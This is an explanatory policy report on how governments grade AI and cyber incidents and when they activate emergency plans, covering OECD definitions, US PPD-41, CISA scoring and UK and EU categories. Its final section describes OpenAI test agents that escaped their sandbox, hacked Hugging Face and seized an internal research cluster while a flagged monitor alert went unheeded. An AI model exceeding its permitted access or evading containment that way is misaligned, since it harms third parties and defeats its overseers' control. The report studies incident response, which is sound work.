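# Severity scales and activation thresholds for AI incidents

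## What is decided when an AI incident is declared an emergency?

A severity scale is a set of levels that ranks how bad an event is or could become. An activation threshold is the level or condition at which a government, under its response plan, switches from routine handling to crisis arrangements, such as a staffed operations room or a standing meeting of ministers. Governments have long used both for storms, epidemics and nuclear accidents, and more recently for cyberattacks. Officials and researchers are now working out whether they can also be used for events that an AI system causes, such as a medical model that leads to the wrong treatment or an autonomous program that escapes the controls of the company running it.

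Some general emergency planning already covers AI. China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. Rules for when to activate a plan are less developed. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an emergency response should begin if human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI.

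### Grading, reporting, activating and declaring

People who talk of "declaring an AI emergency" may have any of four acts in mind, and different people perform them on different evidence.

To grade an incident, an analyst judges where it falls on a severity scale, as US agencies do for cyber incidents. The grade alone need not oblige anyone to act. Reporting an incident means passing on information about it, typically from a company to a regulator and often by a legal deadline. When an organisation decides to activate a response plan, named officials drop other work, take up assigned roles and start to coordinate. Declaring an emergency is a formal statement, by a person or body with the authority to make it, that events have met a threshold. A declaration made under a statute has legal effects. It may let ministers give orders they could not otherwise give, or spend money budgeted for other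 purposes.

An AI incident can be reported and graded as severe without triggering an emergency response. Suppose that 140 hospitals use the same model to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. An update makes the model rank some patients with sepsis, a fast-moving and often fatal reaction to infection, as low priority. In one hospital, a patient dies after a long wait. The hospital tells the developer, which reports the death to the regulator on time, as the law requires. An analyst at the regulator finds one death and a disputed cause, and grades the event as moderate. Two weeks later, after eleven more hospitals have reported similar delays, the analyst raises the grade to severe. The new grade triggers no action because the health ministry's plan covers epidemics, mass-casualty accidents and power failures, but doesn't specify any action for a software fault graded as severe.

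If the ministry had a better plan, it would activate the plan, bring clinicians and engineers together, and ask the hospitals to switch the model off. It could do this without declaring an emergency, since anyone may make a request. Ministers would need the legal powers that come with a declaration only if the developer refused to withdraw the update, or if hospitals had to break staffing rules to cope without the model. The steps can also occur out of order. A ministry might activate its plan in response to a newspaper story, before any company has reported anything.

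Experts keep finding that the link between reporting an AI incident and activating a response is weak. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a closed-door session in London in December 2025, where 36 experts from 12 countries discussed AI incidents. It lists as unresolved whether a company's disclosure should have automatic regulatory consequences or only add to a record of evidence, and says that neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, settles this. It also says that disclosure rules are written as if a regulator had the expertise to interpret what developers send and the legal authority to act on it, which is rarely the case. The document collects ideas that drew notable support at the session, without claiming consensus, so it is better evidence of specialists' concerns than of how either law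 performs.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London policy institute Chatham House, proposes that governments prepare contingency powers for an AI crisis. The powers would let officials demand data quickly, impose temporary limits on how a system operates and open international channels, subject to judicial limits and transparency rules. They would start automatically when pre-defined conditions occur, so no minister would have to make a separate decision to declare an emergency. The proposal shows that a government can combine activation and declaration deliberately, as well as confuse them.

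### Hazards, incidents, disasters and crises

The most widely used vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out five definitions that an expert group and national delegations worked on for more than a year. All five cover an event, circumstance or series of events involving the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, so deliberate misuse counts as well as technical failure.

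| Term | What it means in the OECD paper | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Something that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Near misses belong in this class. | No |
| Serious AI hazard | Something that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster. | No |
| AI incident | Something that leads, directly or indirectly, to injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. | Yes |
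| Serious AI incident | An incident with a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. | Yes |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. | Yes |

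In this scheme, a near miss is an event that could have led to an incident but did not. If a nurse in the hypothetical case had spotted the misranked patient in time, the OECD would classify the event as a hazard, even though the same faulty update would be running in the same number of hospitals.

Several of the tests are hard to apply while an event is still going on. Nobody can know on the first day whether a disruption will prove irreversible. A grave outage that engineers repair within the week would fail that test and would have to qualify as serious in another way, for instance because a patient died. The definition of disaster depends on who suffers it, so a small country could face a disaster where a large one, with the same failure and the same number of casualties, would not. Perset and Aranda also leave each jurisdiction to define "serious". These faults are smaller than they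 look, because the OECD wrote the definitions to support the shared recording and comparison of incidents, and a statistician can wait until an event is over to classify it. The OECD followed the definitions with *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025).

The OECD's list does not include "emergency" or "crisis". Writing on AI usually takes these terms from a May 2025 explainer by M. L. M. Nguyen for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, credit the explainer with distinguishing incidents from emergencies and crises, and with proposing crisis preparedness as a governance aim in its own right. In its later account of the London session, The Future Society also describes incidents that escalate into emergencies or crises, and it uses the phrase "society-wide" for crises. Emergency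 managers commonly use the words in a similar way. An emergency calls for action faster than routine procedures allow. A crisis also strains the institutions that have to act, because the facts are in dispute, existing plans do not fit, or nobody is sure who is in charge.

The OECD's incident classes grade an event by what it has done to people and things, while "emergency" describes what responders need to do next, so the two sometimes conflict. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model (the numbers that make it work) that can help design a dangerous pathogen. No one has been hurt, so under the OECD's classes the theft is a serious hazard. It is also an emergency in the ordinary sense of the word, because intervention can do most in the hours after the theft. A fault that killed one patient last month, and that engineers have since removed from every hospital, is a serious incident that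 calls for an investigation but is no longer an emergency.

Much of the argument about thresholds is over whether harm must already have happened. The Future Society distinguishes "damage-centered" definitions, which require proven harm, from "concern-centered" ones, which also include near misses and hazards. Gomez and colleagues favor acting early for a narrow class of events, when three conditions all hold: the window for intervention is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

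The argument for waiting is that too many events would otherwise qualify. "Could plausibly lead to" sets no minimum probability, so a cautious lawyer could apply it to many ordinary software faults. A government that treated every hazard as a possible emergency would spend its time sorting through them. The three conditions that Gomez and colleagues propose answer most of this worry, but they require someone to estimate the likelihood of severe harm early, with little evidence.

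Participants in London also disagreed about whether an "incident" has to be a discrete event. Some would count rapid job losses from automation as a reportable harm or even a crisis, while others see them as part of a normally working economy. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows for slow harms but does not settle the dispute.

### False alarms and missed emergencies

Any threshold can lead a government to act on a false alarm or fail to act on a real emergency. In the hospital case, acting on a false alarm would take a mostly useful tool away from 140 emergency departments, send staff back to sorting patients by hand, and make them less likely to believe the next warning. Failing to act on a real emergency would leave the faulty update running.

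Moving the threshold trades false alarms against missed emergencies. Let *S* be an event's score based on early evidence, and suppose the government acts whenever *S* is at least *t*. The false-alarm rate is the probability that *S* ≥ *t* when there is no emergency, and the miss rate is the probability that *S* < *t* when there is one. Raising *t* can't increase the false-alarm rate or reduce the miss rate.

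Suppose the health ministry sees 100 clusters of odd results in a year, of which 4 are real emergencies and 96 have ordinary explanations, such as a shortage of nurses. If it acts whenever two hospitals report the same problem, it catches all 4 emergencies but also acts on 30 of the harmless clusters. If it waits for ten hospitals, it acts on only 3 harmless clusters but misses 2 of the 4 emergencies. Which rule is better depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common real emergencies are. A formula can combine the two.

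Better evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed emergencies. If the developer hands over its record of recent changes within a day, officials can tell whether the cause is a faulty update or a shortage of nurses without waiting until ten hospitals are affected. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments without an actionable definition of loss of control invite both false alarms and missed warning signs. A badly worded threshold may therefore be worse than one set somewhat too high or too low, because officials will interpret it inconsistently.

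Keeping the steps separate is also practical because errors have different consequences at each one. An unnecessary report creates some paperwork and takes up an analyst's afternoon. An unnecessary activation pulls senior people off other work, and an unnecessary declaration may restrict a business or suspend ordinary legal protections. It therefore makes sense to set the bar low for reporting and raise it at each later step. The Future Society recommends a similar approach within reporting itself, with mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. A low bar for reporting helps only if someone reviews the reports to judge whether activation is needed.

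### Why AI events are hard to grade

Storms and floods are visible, but officials may be unsure for some time whether an AI system contributed to a harm. Gomez and colleagues applied an eight-part test for international escalation to ten incidents. The first part is whether AI was a causal factor. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin failed the test because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part and the accused already knew some toxicology. For psychological harm from chatbots, it proved impossible to determine at the level of a single conversation whether the harm would have occurred without the AI.

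If an emergency can be declared only after AI's role is proven, the response will tend to start late. One alternative is to declare an emergency based on the effects and investigate the cause later, as health ministries routinely do when they respond to outbreaks before they know where the disease came from. This works less well for AI incidents, because some responses depend on at least suspecting the cause. Hospitals can send extra doctors to the emergency department without knowing why patients are waiting too long, but they have no reason to switch off an AI model until someone suspects it is causing the delays.

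The developer often has the evidence that would settle the question. Companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, as Chatham House notes, and a government cannot coordinate a response to something it cannot see. Gomez and colleagues call the problem "detection asymmetry". The developer may see the triggering event in its own logs and never learn of the harm, while the people who see the harm have no access to the logs. Gomez and colleagues add that developers have the least institutional incentive to report. According to The Future Society, contracts make the problem worse because confidentiality clauses often keep the firm that built a model and the firm that deployed it from looking at each other's data, and each can plausibly blame the other. Ten incidents, scored by the people who designed the test, are a small sample for judging how often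 this happens. The hospital case shows how it can happen, since the information about what the update changed is with the developer while the hospitals know who died.

Finally, one model runs in many places at once, so while a broken scanner harms patients at one hospital, a faulty update can reach all 140 hospitals in the same hour. Each hospital may then see only one or two delayed patients, find an ordinary explanation, and grade its own event as minor. Perset and Aranda accept that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one, but they do not say how many it takes or who should count them.

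## How do governments grade a cyber incident and declare it significant?

Hackers often enter many organisations through one flaw, and each victim may notice only a minor intrusion. Since 2016 the United States has had a definition of a significant cyber incident that lets officials judge such intrusions together. It also has a six-level severity scale, a scoring formula and a procedure for bringing federal agencies into one team. Officials have used that procedure in several real attacks.

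### What makes an incident significant

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016. Presidential directives instruct federal agencies and put no duties on companies. The text of the directive, the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), defines a significant cyber incident as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to US national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to Americans' health and safety, civil liberties or public confidence. Likely harm to any one of these is enough, and a group of related incidents qualifies if together they are likely to cause it.

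Officials can act before anyone suffers because harm need only be "likely". The OECD would still class many events that meet this test as hazards. The harm must also be "demonstrable", which means someone must be able to point to it, but it need not be large. The term "cyber incident" is broad too. It covers any event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently endangers the secrecy, accuracy or availability of systems and data, and it may include a flaw that an attacker could exploit but has not.

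The directive allows officials to add related incidents together, but it sets no minimum number and no test for when two incidents are related. Two break-ins by the same intruder plainly are, but it is harder to decide when different criminals bought the same tool. In practice an analyst has to notice the connection in reports from separate victims. On 9 November 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks, released a more detailed reporting form. It uses standard terms for attackers' methods so that analysts can connect incidents that look separate, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026).

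### Six levels, from white to black

A companion scale, the Cyber Incident Severity Schema, ranks incidents from 0 to 5. The table takes its wording from CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* and its numbering from a November 2026 account by ot.gr, a Greek news site. In the table, "the listed interests" are public health and safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence.

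| Level | Colour and name | What analysts expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White, baseline | Nobody has substantiated the event, or it is inconsequential. |
| 1 | Green, low | An effect on the listed interests is unlikely. |
| 2 | Yellow, medium | An effect on the listed interests is possible. |
| 3 | Orange, high | A demonstrable effect on the listed interests is likely. |
| 4 | Red, severe | A significant effect is likely on any of the listed interests except public confidence, which this level omits. |
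| 5 | Black, emergency | There is an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government, or American lives. |

An incident counts as significant from level 3 (orange) upward. The wording of level 3 closely follows PPD-41's definition of a significant incident. CISA also suggests that a federal agency treat an incident on its own systems as "major" at this level, and that label makes the incident significant under PPD-41.

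The levels don't all measure the same thing. From level 1 to level 3 the probability of harm rises. Between levels 3 and 4 the probability stays at "likely" and the harm gets bigger. Level 5 adds urgency. This makes it hard to place an event with a small chance of a very bad outcome. If analysts think an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of shutting down a regional power grid next month, then on a plain reading the incident "may" affect public safety, which makes it yellow and puts it below the threshold for a significant incident. An intrusion that is almost sure to embarrass the State Department in front of an ally is orange, because the damage to foreign relations is likely and demonstrable. Most people would want the grid case to get more attention. An analyst could reasonably rate it higher by treating the intruder's presence in the grid as a harm to national security in itself, but that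 rating would depend on the analyst's judgment rather than the scale's wording.

*Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, called PPD-41 an important step towards clarifying when the federal government should get involved, but criticised it for neither drawing important distinctions between types of cyber incident nor supplying a standard method for ranking them from 0 to 5.

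### How CISA turns a report into a score

CISA has a method for its own use, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. When a civilian federal agency's top-level security team or IT department identifies an incident that may have compromised a system, the agency has one hour to notify CISA. The agency doesn't need to know the cause, and it can send its best estimates and correct them later. CISA returns a tracking number and a risk rating within another hour, so a federal incident can be graded about two hours after the agency identifies it.

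CISA analysts look at eight factors:

- **Functional impact** is the damage to the victim's ability to provide services. The choices run from no impact to the loss of a critical service.
- **Information impact** is what the attacker took or corrupted, such as personal data, trade secrets or the master passwords to a network.
- **Recoverability** is how hard it will be to get back to normal. Recovery may be predictable with existing staff, predictable with extra help, unpredictable, or impossible, as when an attacker has already posted secret files in public.
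- **Location of observed activity** is how deep the intruder has got. The lowest of seven levels is the outer edge of an office network, and the highest is a safety system such as fire suppression.
- **Observed activity** is what the attacker has been seen doing.
- **Actor characterization** is who the attacker seems to be.
- **Cross-sector dependency** is how much other industries rely on the victim.
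- **Potential impact** is the national effect if the victim's services stopped completely.

The victim supplies the facts it can see, such as which services have failed. CISA's staff assess the attacker, the dependencies and the potential impact, because a single affected agency would have little basis for judging them. This sensible division of work eases the "detection asymmetry" that Gomez and colleagues describe for AI. However, each organisation sets its own thresholds for categorising loss of service, so two agencies may report identical outages differently.

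The score is a weighted average between 0 and 100, as *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, a study of practice among the member states of Europe's main security organisation, explains. Each answer has a number, *s*, and each factor has a weight, *w*. An analyst multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₈*s*₈, where the weights sum to 1.

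CISA then converts the score into a colour. It splits the bottom level in two, with blue for minor events that deserve some further scrutiny and white for negligible ones.

Outsiders cannot reproduce a real score. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an official web tool for trying the method, carries a warning that its settings are notional and differ from the ones the government uses. The following example therefore uses invented weights and numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose that intruders disable the control system that a federal agency uses to route electricity from its dams.

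| Factor | What analysts find | Weight | Number | Weight × number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | A critical service is down | 0.20 | 100 | 20 |
| Information impact | No known loss of data | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Recoverability | Recovery time is unpredictable | 0.10 | 70 | 7 |
| Location | Critical systems | 0.15 | 80 | 12 |
| Observed activity | Deliberate disruption | 0.10 | 80 | 8 |
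| Actor | Unknown | 0.10 | 20 | 2 |
| Cross-sector dependency | Other industries need the power | 0.10 | 60 | 6 |
| Potential impact | Serious regional effect | 0.15 | 60 | 9 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | **64** |

Now suppose that intelligence officers conclude on the second day that a hostile state is responsible, and analysts raise the number for the actor from 20 to 100. The score rises from 64 to 72, and the incident's colour may change, even though nothing has changed at the dams. A grade can therefore rise solely because officials have learned something new. There is a case for this, since a hostile state may have more attacks planned.

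A weighted average also lets low scores offset high ones. With these weights, an incident with the worst possible functional impact and zero on everything else would score only 20. Under the directive's definition, by contrast, one kind of harm is enough to make an incident significant. A weighted average works well for ranking hundreds of routine reports by priority, but less well for catching the rare incident that is extreme in a single respect. For those incidents, it helps that people can still overrule the score. CISA's rating of a federal incident leads only to a suggestion about how the agency should classify it.

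The scoring also depends on someone reporting the incident. Outside the federal government, notifying CISA is mostly voluntary, though some industries have their own rules. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, would require many operators to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but those duties can't begin until a detailed rule is in place. CISA sent a final version of the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk reports that it was still there on 11 November.

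### From a grade to a coordination group

An incident's grade affects how urgently CISA responds, what help it offers and whether it recommends involving more senior people. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, which the Department of Homeland Security published in 2016, describes the severity levels as a guide to how urgent the response should be, how senior its coordinators should be and how much to invest in it. An annex matches the levels to those of the National Response Coordination Center, the operations centre that the federal government staffs for hurricanes and other disasters. This is useful when an attack has physical effects, such as a power cut, because the victims of the hack and the people without electricity may need help from different parts of government.

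PPD-41 adds two bodies. One, the Cyber Response Group, is a standing committee that handles policy. Under the White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive*, the president's cybersecurity coordinator or an equivalent successor chairs it. Its members generally include senior people from the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Treasury, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, and from the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency. The group meets regularly, receives updates on significant incidents, considers options and settles disputes that lower bodies cannot.

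The second body, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, exists only for the length of an incident. It is the main way for agencies to coordinate their work during a significant cyber incident, and it can bring in companies, state governments and foreign partners. The White House provided several ways to form one:

- The Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet members sit, can direct agencies to form a group. The Deputies Committee just below it and the Cyber Response Group can do the same.
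- Two or more agencies that generally take part in the Cyber Response Group can request one.
- Agencies must form one if a significant incident affects an infrastructure operator on a special list. The Secretary of Homeland Security keeps the list, which covers operators where a cyber incident could reasonably be catastrophic for a region or the nation.

On paper, a request from two agencies is enough to form a coordination group, without prior agreement from the president or a cabinet committee. This protects against one reluctant official blocking the response. A group is mandatory when a significant incident affects a listed operator, but someone must first judge the incident significant, and the directive does not say who. For other significant incidents, a group is optional.

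In the dam example, the report and the grade would routinely follow within hours, but the group would not form automatically. If the operator is not on the list, someone at the Department of Energy or CISA has to decide that the event needs a group and request one. American cyber policy therefore ties reporting firmly to grading, but whether a grade leads to crisis arrangements depends mostly on officials' discretion. This is probably right for routine events, because senior officials required to meet after every orange rating would soon start sending junior staff instead.

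### Who does what once the group exists

Three agencies each lead one part of the response. The Department of Justice, acting through the FBI and a joint investigative task force, leads the "threat response". It collects evidence, identifies the attackers, looks for other victims and tries to disrupt the operation. The Department of Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, leads the "asset response", which means helping victims protect and repair their systems and warning others who have the same weakness. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, bringing together what the government knows about the threat and identifying what it doesn't.

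In the dam example, FBI agents would preserve the logs from the disabled control system while CISA's engineers helped restore it and checked whether other dams used the same software. The two jobs can conflict, because an investigator may want to leave a compromised machine running to see what the intruder does next, while an engineer may want to wipe it immediately. This is a large part of why both jobs are in one group.

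The agency that owns the system manages the effects on its own staff, customers and operations, and decides when to switch the system back on. If the incident affects several agencies or services to the public, the White House budget office and the lead agencies for threat and asset response send the owning agency a joint written recommendation, but that agency makes the final decision. When the victim is private, the government typically stays out of business decisions.

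A coordination group has no new legal powers. The directive describes its aim as "unity of effort", and every agency keeps its authority and control of its own people. In the terms used for AI incidents, forming a group activates a plan without declaring an emergency. It mainly takes senior staff time, since each participating agency needs a trained executive for the group and procedures for adding staff when an incident exceeds its normal capacity. The group dissolves when agencies no longer need those procedures, or when one agency can handle what is left.

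### Similar names, different legal effects

US law and policy use three similar labels for serious cyber incidents, and a reader could easily take them for the same thing.

| Label | Who decides | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant cyber incident (PPD-41, 2016) | The directive names no single official | Demonstrable harm to national interests is likely | Agencies may form a coordination group, and sometimes must |
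| Major incident (a 2014 law on federal information security) | The federal agency that suffered the incident | Criteria from the White House budget office | The agency reports to Congress within seven days |
| Declared significant incident (a 2021 law) | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the National Cyber Director | A significant incident has happened or is imminent, and existing resources are probably insufficient | CISA coordinates the asset response and can draw on a special fund |

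The "major incident" label exists so that Congress is told about failures in the government's own systems. A major incident automatically counts as a significant cyber incident under PPD-41, so an agency can bring an event over the threshold without anyone rating it on the colour scale. The budget office's guidance requires an agency to call a breach major if it involves unauthorised access to the personal data of 100,000 people or more. This is about the closest the American system comes to a mechanical trigger, because an official only has to count the people whose records were accessed, rather than predict harm to the national interest.

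The weakness of this process is that the affected agency, which has the most to be embarrassed about, decides whether an incident is major. CISA can suggest that an incident is major after rating it orange, but it cannot force the agency to agree. For stolen records, a fixed numerical threshold limits the agency's discretion. The harm from an outage or a quiet intrusion is harder to count, so the agency has far more room to argue that it is not yet demonstrable.

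Congress created the statutory declaration in November 2021, in a part of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act called the Cyber Response and Recovery Act. The act's definition of a significant incident borrows heavily from PPD-41, including the wording about groups of related incidents, but excludes military, intelligence and other national security systems. The secretary must make the declaration personally. It lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it.

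The declaration mostly makes money available. Congress put $100 million, spread over five years, into a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which CISA can spend on work including hunting for intruders, analysing malicious software and replacing damaged equipment, including for state governments and private companies. The secretary gains no power to order a company to shut down a system. Because the declaration is mainly about funding, one of its criteria is that other resources are likely to fall short. A smaller attack on a dozen poor towns might therefore qualify even if a very grave attack on a rich company with an excellent security team would not.

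No secretary appears to have made a declaration in the law's first three years. Agencies may have had enough money for each incident, in which case the law worked as Congress intended. Or a declaration may offer too little to justify the attention it would attract, since $100 million is little for a national crisis and the secretary would have to announce that the government's ordinary resources were not enough.

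### What happened when officials formed groups

The best-known use of PPD-41 followed the compromise of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software many large organisations use to manage their networks. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates that customers began to install in the spring of 2020. The security firm FireEye exposed the operation on 13 December. Three days later the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that they had formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. In January 2021 the group said that about 18,000 customers had the affected software and that the attackers had gone further into the systems of a much smaller number, including fewer than ten federal agencies.

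The directive's wording about related incidents was meant for this kind of case. A single customer with a suspicious update might have deserved a yellow rating, but thousands of them, in an operation run by one foreign intelligence service, were plainly significant. The definition and the activation procedure worked quickly once officials knew about the attack, and the group formed within days of the disclosure. By then, roughly nine months had passed since the first bad updates went out, because nobody in government had detected the attack. No choice of threshold would have helped them detect it.

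Officials formed another group in March 2021, this time including private companies, after attackers linked to China exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. The White House stood down both groups' surge efforts in April. In the autumn of 2024 the government formed a group again, over Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies that became known as Salt Typhoon. That group overlapped with the period in which no secretary appears to have used the statutory declaration, so the government can form a group without releasing the emergency money.

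The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the SolarWinds and Exchange responses in January 2022. Agencies told its auditors that a central forum had improved coordination and that working with companies had made the response more efficient. They also said that sharing information between agencies was slow and difficult, and some evidence was missing because agencies had kept their logs to different standards. These are largely the participants' own assessments, and people seldom call meetings they attended unhelpful, so the complaints are probably more reliable than the praise.

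When a coordination group dissolves, PPD-41 requires the chair of the Cyber Response Group to order a review, and a report goes to the Cyber Response Group within 30 days. The White House then expects agencies to change their plans where the report calls for it. PPD-41 does not require anyone to publish the report. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a separate Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry, and told it to begin with the events that led to the SolarWinds group. The board instead reviewed a flaw in the widely used Log4j software and never produced a full review of SolarWinds. It had started reviewing Salt Typhoon when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. Outsiders can find out when officials formed these groups far more easily than whether the groups helped.

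### A national plan awaiting its update

PPD-41 sets out the structure, and the National Cyber Incident Response Plan is supposed to explain how to use it. The directive gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to submit a plan, and the department published one in December 2016. The plan predates CISA (which Congress created in 2018), the office of National Cyber Director, and the 2021 declaration.

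In December 2024, CISA released the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft update to the existing plan, for public comment. A notice described the draft as "pre-decisional" and not the government's final position. Comments closed on 14 February 2025. In late November 2026, ot.gr, retelling a *Newsweek* article, still relied on the draft to describe how the United States would handle a level 5 attack. This suggests that no final version had replaced it, although the article does not say so.

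Officials can still act under an old plan, and they formed the coordination groups of 2020 and 2021 under the 2016 text without apparent trouble. It is more of a problem if the offices named in the plan change but the text does not. In November 2026 the White House announced that it would move its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, and fold in the office of the National Cyber Director, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. It gave no completion date. PPD-41 allows an "equivalent successor" to chair the Cyber Response Group, but during a reorganisation people may disagree about who that is, and an agency may not know whom to ask for a coordination group.

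### The British and European categories

The United Kingdom also has six levels but numbers them in the opposite direction. Category 1, the most severe, is a national cyber emergency, and category 6 is a local incident such as an attack on one person. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's technical authority, defines the lower categories largely by the size of the victim. According to WiredGov's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, category 4 covers an attack that has a serious impact on a medium-sized organisation or poses a considerable risk to a large one or to local government. Category 5 covers an attack on a small organisation, a considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large organisation or the government.

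Each British category describes who responds. Law enforcement, probably a regional or local unit, leads in category 5. In category 4, either the National Cyber Security Centre or law enforcement leads, depending on the incident. In a national emergency, ministers provide the strategic direction. In the United States, PPD-41 divides the work by task, so the lead agencies stay the same at every level of a significant incident. The grade matters more in Britain because changing it can change who is in charge. This also gives a police force or an agency a reason to dispute the category when they actually disagree about who should lead.

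The top levels also differ in timing. The United States can rate an incident level 5 when it poses an imminent threat to infrastructure or to lives. Britain's category 1 describes an attack that causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Read literally, the British category applies later, once people have begun to feel the consequences, though ministers can meet sooner.

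The European Union has to decide when one country's problem becomes a problem for all its members. Its main test is in its 2022 directive on network security, known as NIS2, which defines a "large-scale cybersecurity incident" as one that causes more disruption than a member state can handle, or that has a significant impact on at least two member states. The capacity test, like the OECD's definition of an AI disaster, depends on the size of the country. The cross-border test can also produce odd results. A moderately serious outage in Belgium and Luxembourg could qualify, while a much worse one confined to Germany would not if German authorities could manage it.

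## Would the US cyber template catch an AI emergency?

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a long chain of actions with little supervision. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had given these agents a set of test problems to measure how well its models could hack, and nobody had told them to attack another company. This should be an easy case for the American cyber procedures, since it was plainly a hack as well as a failure to control an AI system. If the procedures work poorly here, they will work even worse for a medical model that makes unnoticed errors in assessing patients.

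### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's staff had early warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much that finding mattered. Otto's article *OpenAI* (2026), for the news site CyberScoop, adds that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that OpenAI let the run continue.

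The dates below come from OpenAI, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and press reports. Day 1 is 13 July, the last day of the main attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 July | Up to 1 | Agents under test reach the internet and, from 11 July, run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI does not know. |
| 16 July | 4 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system of unknown origin broke in, and that it has told law enforcement. |
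| 17 July | 5 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | 7 | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to investigate and start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | 8 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion. |
| 21 July | 9 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| 23 July | 11 | A White House official says that the president's technology adviser has had a briefing. |
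| 28 July | 16 | OpenAI says its models also got into four accounts on four other services. |
| 26 August | 45 | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own analysis. |

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the contact on 17 July, when the evidence was badly split between the two companies. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by an attacker it could not identify. OpenAI had the records that would identify the attacker, but thought it might be one of the victims. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI, which had caused the incident, noticed it only after the FBI had been told.

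The agents were also still running. According to OpenAI, they turned back to its internal networks between 13 and 19 July and gained full control of a research cluster. Outside help would probably have been most useful that week, when Hugging Face was cleaning up its own servers and nobody knew where the attack had started.

### Grading the intrusion from day 1 to day 45

The author assigned the grades in the next table by applying the wording of CISA's six levels to what an analyst could have known on each date. The grades have no official standing.

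| Level | Does it fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | On day 1 | Nobody outside Hugging Face had substantiated an intrusion. |
| 1, green | Hard to defend from day 4 | An unknown attacker had taken credentials from a platform that many organisations use, so wider harm was more than a remote possibility. |
| 2, yellow | From day 4, and still defensible on day 45 | Harm to economic security or public confidence was possible, but Hugging Face had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. |
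| 3, orange | Arguable from day 9, and the better fit by day 45 | Demonstrable harm to public confidence had become likely. |
| 4, red | No | This level requires a significant effect on something other than public confidence. |
| 5, black | No | Nothing suggested an imminent threat to infrastructure on a wide scale, to the government's stability or to lives. |

On day 4 the known damage was unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. A cautious analyst could have argued for orange even then, because a hostile state might have been behind the attack and planning to slip malicious code into files that others download. But Hugging Face said it had checked its published software and found it clean.

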